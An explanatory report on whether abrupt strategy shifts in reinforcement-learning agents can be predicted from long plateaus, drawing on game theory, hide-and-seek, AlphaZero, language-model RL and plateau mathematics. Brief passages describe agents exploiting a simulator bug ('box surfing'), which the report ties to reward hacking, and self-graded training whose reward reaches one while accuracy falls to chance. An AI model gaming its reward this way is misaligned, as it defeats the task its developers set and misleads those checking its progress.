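# Predicting Abrupt Strategy Shifts in Trained Agents from the Dynamics of Long Plateaus

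## What counts as an abrupt strategy shift, and what would predicting one require?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and changes so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Engineers track training by plotting the agent's average reward against the number of updates. On many of these plots, the reward stays level for a long time and then changes sharply within a few updates. The level stretch is a plateau, and the short stretch in which behaviour moves from one stable pattern to another is a transition. A transition is a strategy shift if the agent afterwards pursues reward by a different method, rather than using the same method with more skill.

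The agent trained in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between skill and method. Its task was to find a piece of cheese on a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. For part of training, the agent headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Later it went straight to the cheese, which was a change of method, whereas reaching the corner in fewer steps would have been an increase in skill.

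An engineer who could predict an abrupt strategy shift while the score was still flat could stop the run, or at least inspect the model's internals before the shift happened. Discussing whether anyone can do this requires some terms from reinforcement learning and evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviours spread through populations.

### A game with two stable outcomes

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 4. A hunter who chooses hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone earns 1. These payoffs come from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work that matches the terms of game theory to those of reinforcement learning.

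A hunter's policy is the rule, stored in its parameters, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here there is only one situation, so a single number p, the probability of hunting stag, describes the whole policy. The reward is the payoff the hunter receives, which is 4, 3 or 1. A gradient update changes the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the expected reward. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability q, stag earns 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q on average and hare earns 3, so the update raises p when q is above 2/3 and lowers it when q is below 2/3.

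In self-play, the partner is a copy or an earlier version of the agent. With an exact copy, q equals p, so the direction of learning depends on how often the agent already hunts stag. If it does so more than two thirds of the time, it will learn to hunt stag every time. Otherwise, it will drift towards hare.

Both end points are Nash equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player has an incentive to deviate. Garrido-Merchán describes it in training terms as a point where one more step of policy improvement on any single agent changes nothing. The mixture at p = 2/3 is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one, because even a small change in p moves the learner away from it to one side or the other.

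An equilibrium can still fall short of the best available reward. Elliott and colleagues define regret as the highest expected reward that any policy the model can represent could achieve, minus the current policy's expected reward. The best for a self-playing pair is 4, so two hare hunters have a regret of 1, although neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Moving towards the better outcome also lowers their reward at first. When both hunt stag with the same probability p, each earns 3 − 2p + 3p² on average, which is 3 at p = 0, about 2.67 at p = 1/3, 3 again at p = 2/3, and 4 only at p = 1. An average reward of 3 can therefore come from an agent that never hunts stag or from one that is about to start always hunting it.

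### The replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory replaces the single learner with a large population in which a share p uses strategy 1 and everyone else uses strategy 2. Taylor and Jonker introduced the standard law of motion for such populations in 1978. For two strategies it reduces, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, show, to

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(f₁ − f₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the average payoffs of the two strategies against the population as it stands.

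The last factor, f₁ − f₂, sets the direction of change. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads, and it spreads faster when the gap is larger. The factor p reflects that a strategy spreads through those who already use it, by imitation or by offspring. Growth is slow with few users and never starts with none. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, call such dynamics non-innovative, since an extinct strategy cannot reappear. The factor 1 − p is the share of the population not yet using the strategy. The product p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the population is evenly split. At p = 0.001 it is about 250 times smaller, so even a strategy with a solid advantage spreads very slowly at first.

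For a learning agent, p is again the probability of an action. Garrido-Merchán collects theorems showing that certain simple learning rules follow the replicator equation over any fixed period as their step size approaches zero. The match is looser for the methods in common use. If a hunter represents p as a logistic function of one parameter and updates that parameter by plain gradient ascent, a second factor of p(1 − p) appears, which keeps p near 0 or 1 for longer but does not move the turning point.

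In the stag hunt the equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3p − 2). Without noise, every starting value of p below 2/3 leads to hare and every one above it leads to stag. These two ranges are the outcomes' basins of attraction. For any game of this type, Traulsen and Hauert give the boundary as (d − b)/(a − b − c + d), where strategy 1 earns a against itself and b against strategy 2, and strategy 2 earns c against strategy 1 and d against itself. With a = 4, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 3, the boundary is 2/3. Hare's basin is therefore twice the size of stag's, although players earn less when they all choose hare than when they all choose stag.

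A flat score doesn't guarantee that the learner's policy has settled in one of these basins, so one has to check the policy separately. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two agents learn rock-paper-scissors against each other, and one agent's probability of playing rock falls from 0.4 to 0.138 over two thousand steps. Each agent's win rate against its current opponent stays flat because the two policies rotate together.

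### Three causes of the same curve

A long plateau followed by a steep rise can happen in at least three ways, which differ considerably in how early anyone could predict the rise.

Smooth growth can look abrupt when it is measured with an all-or-nothing metric. Suppose a pair of hunters catches its stag in a share q of rounds, and a researcher counts a session as a success only if the pair catches one in each of twenty rounds. The success rate is then q to the twentieth power. As q rises from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 to 1, the reported score rises from 0.08% to 1.2% to 12% to 100%. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses the same formula for chains of reasoning steps, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the extreme case of a pass mark, where the reported score is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. Researchers dispute how many of the jumps reported in language models arise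 this way. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes them to the metric, while the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accepts this explanation for some cases but not all. Where the metric is the cause, plotting q instead shows the smooth growth.

Fast growth from a very small start produces a similar curve even under a good metric. If the game is changed so that one hunter can bring down a stag alone and earns 4 either way, stag beats hare by 1 at every mixture, there is no threshold, and the replicator equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p). The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), then rises steadily by 1 per unit of time. From a start of one in a million, p needs about 9.2 units to reach 1% and another 9.2 to go from 1% to 99%, so half the time passes before the growth is visible on an ordinary plot. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting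 for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives the same additive change in log-odds for the success rate of a model that trains on right-or-wrong rewards, with a step size that depends on how the method weights its problems. Anyone who can measure p while it is tiny, and knows how the step size varies, can extrapolate the curve and predict when the rise will come. Measuring p that early is difficult, because an action with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a thousand batches of a thousand episodes.

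The original stag hunt, by contrast, allows a jump between two stable states. If a tenth of a population of hare hunters try stag for a while, the population goes back to hare, and the log-odds show no upward trend to extrapolate. The population can switch to stag if a rare run of accidents carries p past 2/3 despite the pull back towards hare, or if the game itself changes. If the payoff for hunting stag alone rises gradually from 1 towards 3, the boundary falls from 2/3 towards 0 (it is 1/11 at a payoff of 2.9). Once the payoff reaches 3, hare is no longer stable, and any trace of stag is enough for the population to switch.

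Random variation can strongly affect whether a shift occurs. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) examines training in which a model grades its own answers. Above a certain number of training problems, the model comes to give the same answer to every problem, and its self-assessed reward goes to one while its accuracy falls to chance. Near that number, sampling noise alone determines which of several runs with identical settings collapse in this way.

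These causes can also combine. A metric with a pass mark can make a real jump look sharper, and a strategy that has just crossed a boundary may still have a long way to grow. A better metric, a log-odds plot and a small disturbance to test whether the agent returns to its old strategy would usually distinguish the causes, though the disturbance means interfering with the run.

### Four tasks under one name

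"Predicting a strategy shift" can mean four different things, and success at one carries over to the others less than one might hope.

Even someone who knows every setting of a training run can often give only a probability that a shift will occur before the run ends. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the top layers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with random values 80 times and trained each copy further on the same mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the copies fell into two clusters. Some stayed near 0% accuracy because they never learned to answer in the required format, and the others reached at least 25%, the level of guessing. The two clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. When questions made up 5% of the data, most copies failed, and above 20% all of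 them learned the format. The chance of success varied smoothly with the share of questions, which could not have been seen from a single run.

Predicting when the shift will come is harder. The natural quantity to use is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of training that a transition starts now, given that it has not started yet. Suppose the hazard is a constant 1% per thousand steps. The average wait is then 100,000 steps, but one run in ten leaves the plateau before about step 10,500 and one in ten is still there after step 229,000. The expected remaining wait is also the same however long the plateau has already lasted, so even a forecaster who knew this hazard exactly could not say when the shift would come. Advance warning is possible only if the hazard rises before the shift and someone can observe the rise.

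Predicting which strategy the agent will shift to is a separate problem. It is trivial in the stag hunt, because an agent that stops hunting hare can only switch to stag. With dozens of possible strategies, a forecaster might correctly conclude that the current one will not last without knowing what will replace it. For anyone worried about a particular unwanted behaviour, predicting the replacement matters most.

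Finally, early detection means noticing that a transition has begun before the score shows it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that in most failed runs, other metrics show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The guide's preferred metric is entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. A fall from about 0.4 towards 0.05 points to a coming collapse into repetitive output. This is useful, but an agent whose entropy is falling has already started to change, so the method is closer to detection than prediction.

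### How to score a forecast

The span of 30 to 100 steps is a lead time, the number of training steps between a warning and the event it warns of. A lead time means little without a false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs without the event in which the warning still occurs. A warning issued at the first step of every run would have a long lead time, but its false-alarm rate would be 100%.

The table below shows invented data for eight runs of 100,000 steps each. An internal signal varies between 0 and 1, and an alarm goes off when it first passes a set level.

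| Run | Highest signal | Shift begins | Passes 0.5 | Lead time | Passes 0.3 | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| B | 0.91 | 71,000 | 71,500 | −500 | 66,000 | 5,000 |
| C | 0.88 | 18,000 | 18,200 | −200 | 17,000 | 1,000 |
| D | 0.74 | 90,000 | 89,900 | 100 | 84,000 | 6,000 |
| E | 0.41 | never | never | none | 55,000 | false alarm |
| F | 0.33 | never | never | none | 80,000 | false alarm |
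| G | 0.29 | never | never | none | never | none |
| H | 0.12 | never | never | none | never | none |

Every run that shifted had a higher peak signal than every run that did not, but the peak is known only once the run is over. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm scores perfectly on the usual classification statistics, catching all four shifts with no false alarms. However, it goes off on average 150 steps after the shift has begun, and it never gives more than 100 steps of warning. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 gives between 1,000 and 6,000 steps of warning, but it also causes false alarms in two of the four runs that did not shift.

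A probability forecast must also be calibrated, meaning that when the forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, it should follow about 30% of the time. Half the runs in the table shift, so someone who gave every run a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish the runs that shift from those that don't. Few real collections would have such a high proportion of shifts, and calibration matters a great deal when shifts are rare. Suppose ten runs in a thousand shift, and an alarm catches all ten with a false-alarm rate of only 5%. The alarm will also go off in about fifty of the quiet runs, so the right forecast after an alarm is roughly one chance in six.

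## Which abrupt shifts have been recorded in self-play and reinforcement learning?

Researchers have mostly described individual shifts, some in great detail, and have published very few counts of what share of runs shift at all. That share is needed to turn an alarm into a probability. The best-documented cases come from hide-and-seek, chess, language models that write programs, very small networks and poker.

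### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents against each other in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One to three hiders and one to three seekers play in an arena with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of an episode. After that, the hiders earn 1 while all of them are out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earn the opposite. Agents get no reward for using the boxes or ramps, but over several hundred million episodes of self-play they found six strategies, each leading to the next.

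| Strategy | Team | Episodes before it appeared | Wait since the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | early in training | – |
| Building a fort from locked boxes | hiders | about 25 million | about 25 million |
| Climbing into the fort by a ramp | seekers | about 100 million | 75 million |
| Locking the ramps far away | hiders | about 110 million | 10 million |
| "Surfing" to the fort on top of a box | seekers | about 380 million | 270 million |
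| Locking every box before building | hiders | after box surfing | – |

The waits differ by a factor of 27, so nobody could have predicted the next one from the earlier ones. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even while standing on a box it is holding. This exploit of the simulator is related to reward hacking, which is discussed in a later section.

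Reward did not track these shifts well. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock every box, probably because small teams ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues therefore measured how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked, and plotted three independent runs. The date of a shift also depends somewhat on the criterion. Ramp defence appears at about 110 million episodes according to the waits in the table, but at 132.3 million, or 34 hours of training, in the team's comparison of batch sizes.

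Small changes to the set-up determined whether some strategies appeared. Training with batches of 64,000 or 32,000 short stretches of play reached ramp defence, but training with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. Without walls, and with the number and shape of the boxes fixed, the agents stopped after two strategies. In another version, hiders also earned reward for eating food that kept reappearing somewhere in a central square, which made it worthwhile to build a fort around the whole square. They learned this after about 15 billion samples when the square was one sixth as wide as the arena, and after 45 billion when it was one fifth as wide. When it was one quarter as wide, they built a small fort instead and ignored the food.

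### Chess openings in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied copies of its chess network saved throughout a million training steps. They recorded the probability that each copy gave to each opening move before any search. To test what each copy had learned about chess, they also fitted a linear formula that predicts a human concept, such as the balance of material, from the activity in one layer of the network. If the formula works on positions it was not fitted to, the layer contains information about the concept.

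For about 25,000 steps, the network gave all opening moves roughly equal probability. It then adopted 1. e4, the advance of the king's pawn, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the combined probability of four standard replies to 1. e4 rose from 20%, the level expected from random choice, to 80%. Many of the human concepts became easier to read from the network around step 32,000.

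Only the choice of openings plateaued. The network learned the value of the pieces mainly between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and its play improved meanwhile. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between saved copies before he saw any of the measurements. He judged that the copy from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it had a better grasp of material. McGrath and colleagues suggest that good openings bring a tangible advantage only once the network has learned enough about piece value, which would make piece value a precursor of opening knowledge. The order of events fits this explanation, but they did not test it by preventing the network from learning one to see whether it still learned the other.

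When the team repeated the training, the concepts developed at much the same times, but the networks did not always favour the same moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, Black has two replies of about equal merit. Two of four runs gave the Berlin Defence a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the older reply, 3...a6, between 85% and 90%. One run could have been used to predict fairly well when the next would learn its openings, but not which reply it would favour. The predicted timing would hold only for runs with the same settings. McGrath and colleagues point out that it would change if the program updated the networks that generate its practice games more or less often than every 1,000 steps.

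### Language models that start from zero

Grokking is a jump in performance long after a model appeared to have stopped improving. Researchers first described it in small arithmetic tasks, where a network memorised its training examples long before it could answer new ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the word slightly differently, for a jump in the training reward itself after a long stretch near zero.

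The main experiment uses puzzles based on the game *Manufactoria*, in which the model writes a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented the programming language, so no model could have seen it before. In the HAS puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours. The language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each. Training it with a reward of 1 for a program that passes every test, and 0 for anything else, did not improve it. The training method relies on differences in reward between several attempts at the same problem, and there are none when every attempt fails.

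Sun and colleagues overcame this by first rewarding the share of tests that a program passed. That reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, with the model still producing almost no complete solutions. They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The model solved fewer than 1% of the problems it tried for about 450 steps, before its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The success rate stayed below 1% during the plateau, but it could still have improved a hundredfold. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 programs in all. At a rate of 0.01%, about one program would succeed every thirteen steps, while at 1%, seven or eight would succeed in each step. Both rates look like zero on an ordinary plot.

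The team saw the same pattern with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, on the same puzzles. It also appeared when Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on a task family called REGEX and on programs that simulate bouncing balls. In the bouncing-ball task, the success rate jumped to about 70% at around step 200, although the model could already solve a few of the problems at the start. On REGEX, the team kept training after the model had mastered the task, and its performance eventually collapsed. The four curves show that the pattern occurs in more than one model and task. They are much weaker evidence about whether 450 steps is a typical wait, because the training settings fix the same random seed throughout and each curve appears to be a single run.

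The model made its jump earlier when the team put the model's past successes back into the training data, and also when it received the results of failed tests while writing. Its previous training mattered too. A model that had trained on REGEX went on to master HAS, since both involve finding patterns in a tape, but a model that had trained on COMPR, a family of similar difficulty in which the colours stand for binary digits, did not.

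On a harder family called PREPEND, the reward for partial success rose for a while and levelled off, but the model never wrote a complete solution. Partial success had also levelled off on HAS, shortly before the 450-step plateau that ended in mastery. Someone watching only partial success would have had little reason to expect such different outcomes.

### Sudden switches in small networks and people

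*Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2023) gives a rare count of how often a plateau ends. In the study, 99 people and 99 small neural networks did the same task. The people saw a cloud of moving coloured dots and pressed one of two keys according to its direction. The colour was random at first, but then, without any announcement, it indicated the right key for 500 trials. People could continue to judge the motion, but those who used the colour did far better on trials where the motion was hard to see.

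The networks had one input for motion and one for colour, and multiplied each by an adjustable weight and an adjustable gate. Training added random noise to every update and penalised the size of the gates, which pushed the gate of any useless input towards zero. The networks learned from correct answers rather than reward, so this is not reinforcement learning, but a change from relying on motion to relying on colour is a clear strategy shift.

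Löwe and colleagues called a switch abrupt if accuracy rose more steeply than for anyone in a control group for whom the colour never became useful. By this standard, 49 of the 99 people and 46 of the 99 networks switched abruptly. The average delay before the switch was 130 trials (SD 95) for the people and 175 (SD 105) for the networks. Among more complex networks with a hidden layer, only 18 of 99 switched abruptly. Some of the remaining networks may have improved gradually. But in the simple networks that did not switch abruptly, the colour gate had reached an average of only 0.07 by the end, compared with 0.7 in those that did.

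The timing of the switches did not differ significantly from a uniform distribution, although a test on 46 switches could easily miss a moderate peak. The order of the trials also did not seem to determine which networks switched. Each network had been matched to a person, and the networks that switched were matched to people who also switched no more often than expected by chance.

The networks began to change internally almost as soon as the colour became useful. In the first five trials after that point, training pushed harder on the colour gate in the networks that would later switch (0.05 on average) than in the others (0.01). The networks that would later switch then built up knowledge of the colour in their weights, while a nearly closed gate kept it from affecting their answers. Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge". These early changes are encouraging for predicting a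 switch, but the researchers grouped the networks after training had finished, and the early signal varied so much among those that switched (standard deviation 0.07) that it might not have picked out individual networks in advance.

### Collapses in multi-agent training

An abrupt shift can also come entirely from a change imposed on the agent. Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by self-play on Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player puts in one chip and may then bet another. With perfect play on both sides, the first player loses about 0.056 chips a hand. Halfway through 20,000 hands, Kujur took away the first player's ability to bet or call. Across 20 runs, that player's average result fell from −0.041 to −0.926 over an average of four hands.

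Simple arithmetic gives almost exactly this number. The first player can now only check and then fold, so the opponent wins a chip whenever it bets. The learning rule makes the opponent choose at random 15% of the time, and half of those choices are checks, so it bets on 92.5% of hands. The remaining hands go to a showdown and average out to zero, which leaves the first player with an average of −0.925 chips per hand. The opponent also had very little to learn, because it can hold only three different cards and a bet now wins with all of them.

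Two control experiments, with five runs each, show that the opponent's learning caused most of the loss. When Kujur froze both players' strategies at the moment of the change, the loss was only 0.141. Against an opponent that kept to the equilibrium strategy, it was 0.228. When the first player could no longer make the opening bet but could still call or fold later, the result barely changed, ending at −0.065. The size of the collapse also depended on the learning method. Runs with two other methods, PPO and REINFORCE, ended at −0.500, which is what an opponent would win by betting on a coin toss, so the opponent in those runs may not have learned to exploit its advantage at all.

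The length of the plateau had no bearing on this collapse. *A Minimal Decision Capacity Threshold Prevents Catastrophic Exploitation in Self-Play RL* describes a smaller version of the experiment in which early, middle and late removal of moves were equally damaging. Measuring the agents beforehand could not have predicted when the change would come, but anyone who knew about the change could have worked out its result from the rules. Kujur found that giving the moves back reversed the collapse. More training alone does not seem to be enough, since in *When Actions Disappear* (2026), a related study in which an adversary chose which moves to remove, the affected agents did not recover however long they trained.

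Multi-agent training can also become unstable while the rules stay the same. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained groups of agents to reach a common goal on a grid, using 19 combinations of grid size and crowding with 50 random seeds each. With 16 agents on a 16-by-16 grid, coordination improved smoothly. With 18 agents on a 24-by-24 grid, it repeatedly collapsed and recovered, as each agent's learning changed the conditions that the others had adapted to. In the most crowded settings, the agents almost never all reached the goal. Yamaguchi describes a sharp boundary between these regimes, but it separates different settings, and a single training run stays on one side of it. The boundary can help someone choose a safe setting, but it doesn't predict when the next collapse will happen within a run.

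### Plateaus that nobody reports

In nearly all these cases, researchers identified the shift afterwards. Löwe and colleagues dated each switch by fitting a curve to a network's full accuracy record, and Baker and colleagues named their six strategies after seeing what the agents did. This is a sensible way to describe a shift, but it makes the preceding plateau look more like a sign of a coming shift than it did at the time.

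Researchers also have little reason to write about a plateau on which nothing happens, but Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) did so in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*. They trained a small language model to find paths through a network of ten branches with ten points each, a task it never solved at the start. Its success rate stayed at zero under four training methods, three of them meant to help when success is rare, each run for up to 24 hours or 1,000 updates. Training about five times longer with the two slowest methods made no difference. The model did learn the task once half of its training problems were easier ones with five branches of five points. When the easier problems had two branches, or only two points per branch, the model learned only those, and its reward levelled off at about 0.5.

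Some plateaus cannot end because the model fails every attempt and so has nothing to learn from. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps for this reason. When the success rate is very low but not zero, results can vary so much between runs that reporting only one would be misleading. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model started with 0.23% correct answers, or about 0.6 per step. After 80 steps, one run had reached 8.9% and was still rising, while another with the same settings but a different random seed was at 1.3%.

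The choice of seed can make an effect appear where none exists. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that changing the number of processor threads seemed to cut the share of small networks that grokked from 95% to 55%, but the effect disappeared when the researchers compared the runs seed by seed. Zhao and colleagues trained models of different sizes to add numbers, and found that performance improved smoothly with size for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others.

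Runs that stop early further distort the record. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), one version of the reward produced a late rise only in the longest run, which lasted 310 steps. The runs with the other two seeds ended at steps 180 and 230, so nobody knows whether they would have risen too. Stopping early also makes plateaus look shorter than they are. If the chance of a shift is a constant 0.1% per step, the true average wait is 1,000 steps. If every run stops at step 1,000, about 63% will shift in time, and the average wait among those will be only about 420 steps. Statisticians can correct for this by counting each run without a shift as a wait of at least 1,000 steps, but only if researchers recorded those runs.

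## Why does a learner stay on a plateau, and what sets its length?

Whether a longer run would end a plateau depends on what keeps the learner on it. The simplest cause is that an agent learns slowly about actions it rarely takes. Suppose an agent has two actions, a right one that earns 1 and a wrong one that earns 0, and it chooses the right one with probability p. Most agents use a formula called softmax to turn adjustable scores into probabilities. With two actions, softmax reduces to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where the single parameter θ is the log-odds of the right action.

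The expected reward is simply p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). Gradient ascent moves θ at a speed equal to that slope, so dθ/dt = p(1 − p). The probability then changes at the slope times the speed, which gives

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

One unit of time is 1/(learning rate) updates, or 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01. Integrating the equation gives the time between two values of p as the change in 2 log(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p. Going from 1% to 10% takes about 95 units, and going from 10% to 90% takes about 27. The 1/p term dominates when p is small, so an agent that starts at 0.1% needs about 1,000 units to reach 10%.

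Under the replicator equation with a payoff advantage of 1, dp/dt = p(1 − p), p takes only 2.4 units of time to go from 1% to 10% and 4.4 for the rest. There is hardly a plateau, even though the task and the starting point are the same. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) trace the difference to the way plain policy gradient multiplies the update to each action's score by the action's current probability. The replicator equation corresponds to the same update without that factor.

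### How the update rule changes the wait

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several methods for training language models on right-or-wrong rewards optimize different increasing functions of p, the probability of a correct answer. REINFORCE optimizes p itself. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct answers in a batch, approximately optimizes log p. GRPO, which divides each reward's deviation from the average by the standard deviation, approximately optimizes twice the arcsine of √p. Dividing by the variance instead gives the log-odds.

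Multiplying p²(1 − p)² by the slope of each method's function gives the two-action agent's learning speed under that method. The table shows the resulting times. Learning rates differ between methods, so the times are best compared along each row.

| Method | dp/dt | 0.1% to 1% | 1% to 10% | 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p²(1 − p)² | 905 | 95 | 27 |
| GRPO | (p(1 − p))^1.5 | 43 | 14 | 11 |
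| Rejection sampling | p(1 − p)² | 2.3 | 2.5 | 13 |
| Division by the variance | p(1 − p) | 2.3 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

An agent that starts at 0.1% spends 97% of its time below 10% under REINFORCE, but only about a quarter under rejection sampling. The rejection-sampling row also applies to a learner that imitates a teacher's correct examples. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) draws the same contrast in a similar model, where REINFORCE scales the step by the probability of the sampled action and imitation does not.

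These times are for a method that uses the exact value of p. In practice, the method estimates p from a fixed number of attempts at each problem, and the plateau returns. With eight attempts per problem and p far below 1/8, Davis and Recht's finite-sample formula implies a learning speed of about 2.6p² under GRPO and 8p² under rejection sampling. Both are faster than REINFORCE by a constant factor, but the wait is again proportional to 1/p.

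### Batches without a success

At p = 0.001, a batch of 512 attempts contains no success about 60% of the time (0.999 to the power 512), and a batch without a success gives no signal. The average update is still the one in the equation, but it comes entirely from the batches that contain a success, so two runs with the same settings can diverge depending on when their successes occur. The rarer the successes, the more the end of the plateau depends on luck, and at p = 0 the plateau never ends.

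Predicting when this kind of plateau will end requires knowing the update rule, the learning rate and p. Under REINFORCE, a 10% error in p produces an error of about 10% in the predicted wait. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within 10% takes about 100,000 attempts, or nearly 200 batches of 512. The usual training records are too coarse to estimate p this precisely for individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a method that makes eight attempts at a problem yields only a count from 0/8 to 8/8. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% scores 0/8 more than 99% of the time, so it is hard to distinguish from one the model can never solve.

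### A third action can deepen the trap

With three actions, plain policy gradient can lower the probability of the best action before raising it. Suppose the actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent chooses them with probabilities of 1%, 94% and 5%. Its average reward is 0.861. Each action's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This rate is 0.01 × 0.139, or about 0.0014, for the best action, and 0.94 × 0.039, or about 0.037, for the second best. The second-best action's score therefore rises about 26 times as fast, and the probability of the best action falls. This happens because the third action pulls the average below 0.9.

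Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. They ran plain policy gradient with the same three rewards, but started it with 94% on the worst action and 1% on the best. It took more than 7,000 updates to escape from a suboptimal action. Their alternative gives more weight to updates from surprising good actions and less to updates from surprising bad ones. For the extreme version, which ignores all actions that do worse than average, they prove a bound on the escape time that grows only logarithmically as the best action gets rarer. For tasks with many steps, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, prove that plain softmax policy gradient can be very slow even without sampling noise. In their worst case, the number of updates grows as the number of states raised to a power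 that rises exponentially with the length of the task.

A useless action can also slow an agent's response to a change in its opponent. Hennes and colleagues had an agent play matching pennies, which it wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. When the researchers added a third action that always lost, the agent's shortfall against the best single choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. With the replicator-like method, the shortfall stayed constant.

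The same equations apply when p is the weight of a whole strategy rather than the probability of one action. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a model that picks one of several fixed policies at random and then follows it. They prove that under gradient ascent, the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward goes to zero. Among equally rewarding policies, those that start with more weight gain weight relative to the others.

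To test the idea, they trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer half the time as "Alice", who answered only questions labelled A, and half the time as "Bob", who answered only those labelled B. The questions were otherwise identical. Reinforcement learning on A questions made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to 0% on B. The researchers could track this shift because every answer began with a name. A strategy that emerges during ordinary training has no such marker, so a forecaster would first have to recognise it while it was still rare.

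### Ray interference

An agent that learns several skills with one network can collect too little data on some of them. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) gives two conditions for this. The skills must interfere, meaning that an update that improves one makes another worse. The agent must also learn from its own behaviour, so that it gets little data on skills it rarely performs.

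In their smallest example, an agent faces two situations with two possible actions. The first action is right in situation 1 and the second in situation 2. Each situation has its own adjustable weight, but a third weight favours one action over the other in both. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations, then

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂),

and the equation for J₂ is the same with the two swapped. The first term is the two-action case again, doubled because two weights now contribute. The second term is the damage done when the other skill pulls the shared weight its own way.

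Suppose the agent starts with J₁ = 5% and J₂ = 30%. J₂ then rises at 0.078 per unit of time while J₁ falls at 0.005. The total reward goes up, so the training curve looks healthy. Once J₂ is close to 1, it almost stops pushing J₁ down, but J₁ has to recover from its reduced value. J₁ then grows at a rate of about 2J₁², so recovery takes roughly 50 units of time from 1% and 500 from 0.1%.

The agent is then close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although some directions still lead to improvement. It will eventually leave without relying on chance, unlike a pair of hare hunters, who need a run of random mistakes to switch to stag. In simulations that started at low performance, 20% of runs passed through a plateau on which total progress fell to 0.00001 or less per unit of time. Either giving each skill its own network or choosing the training actions at random removed these very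 flat plateaus. With eight competing skills, the agent typically learned about three before the first plateau and then mostly one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the one before.

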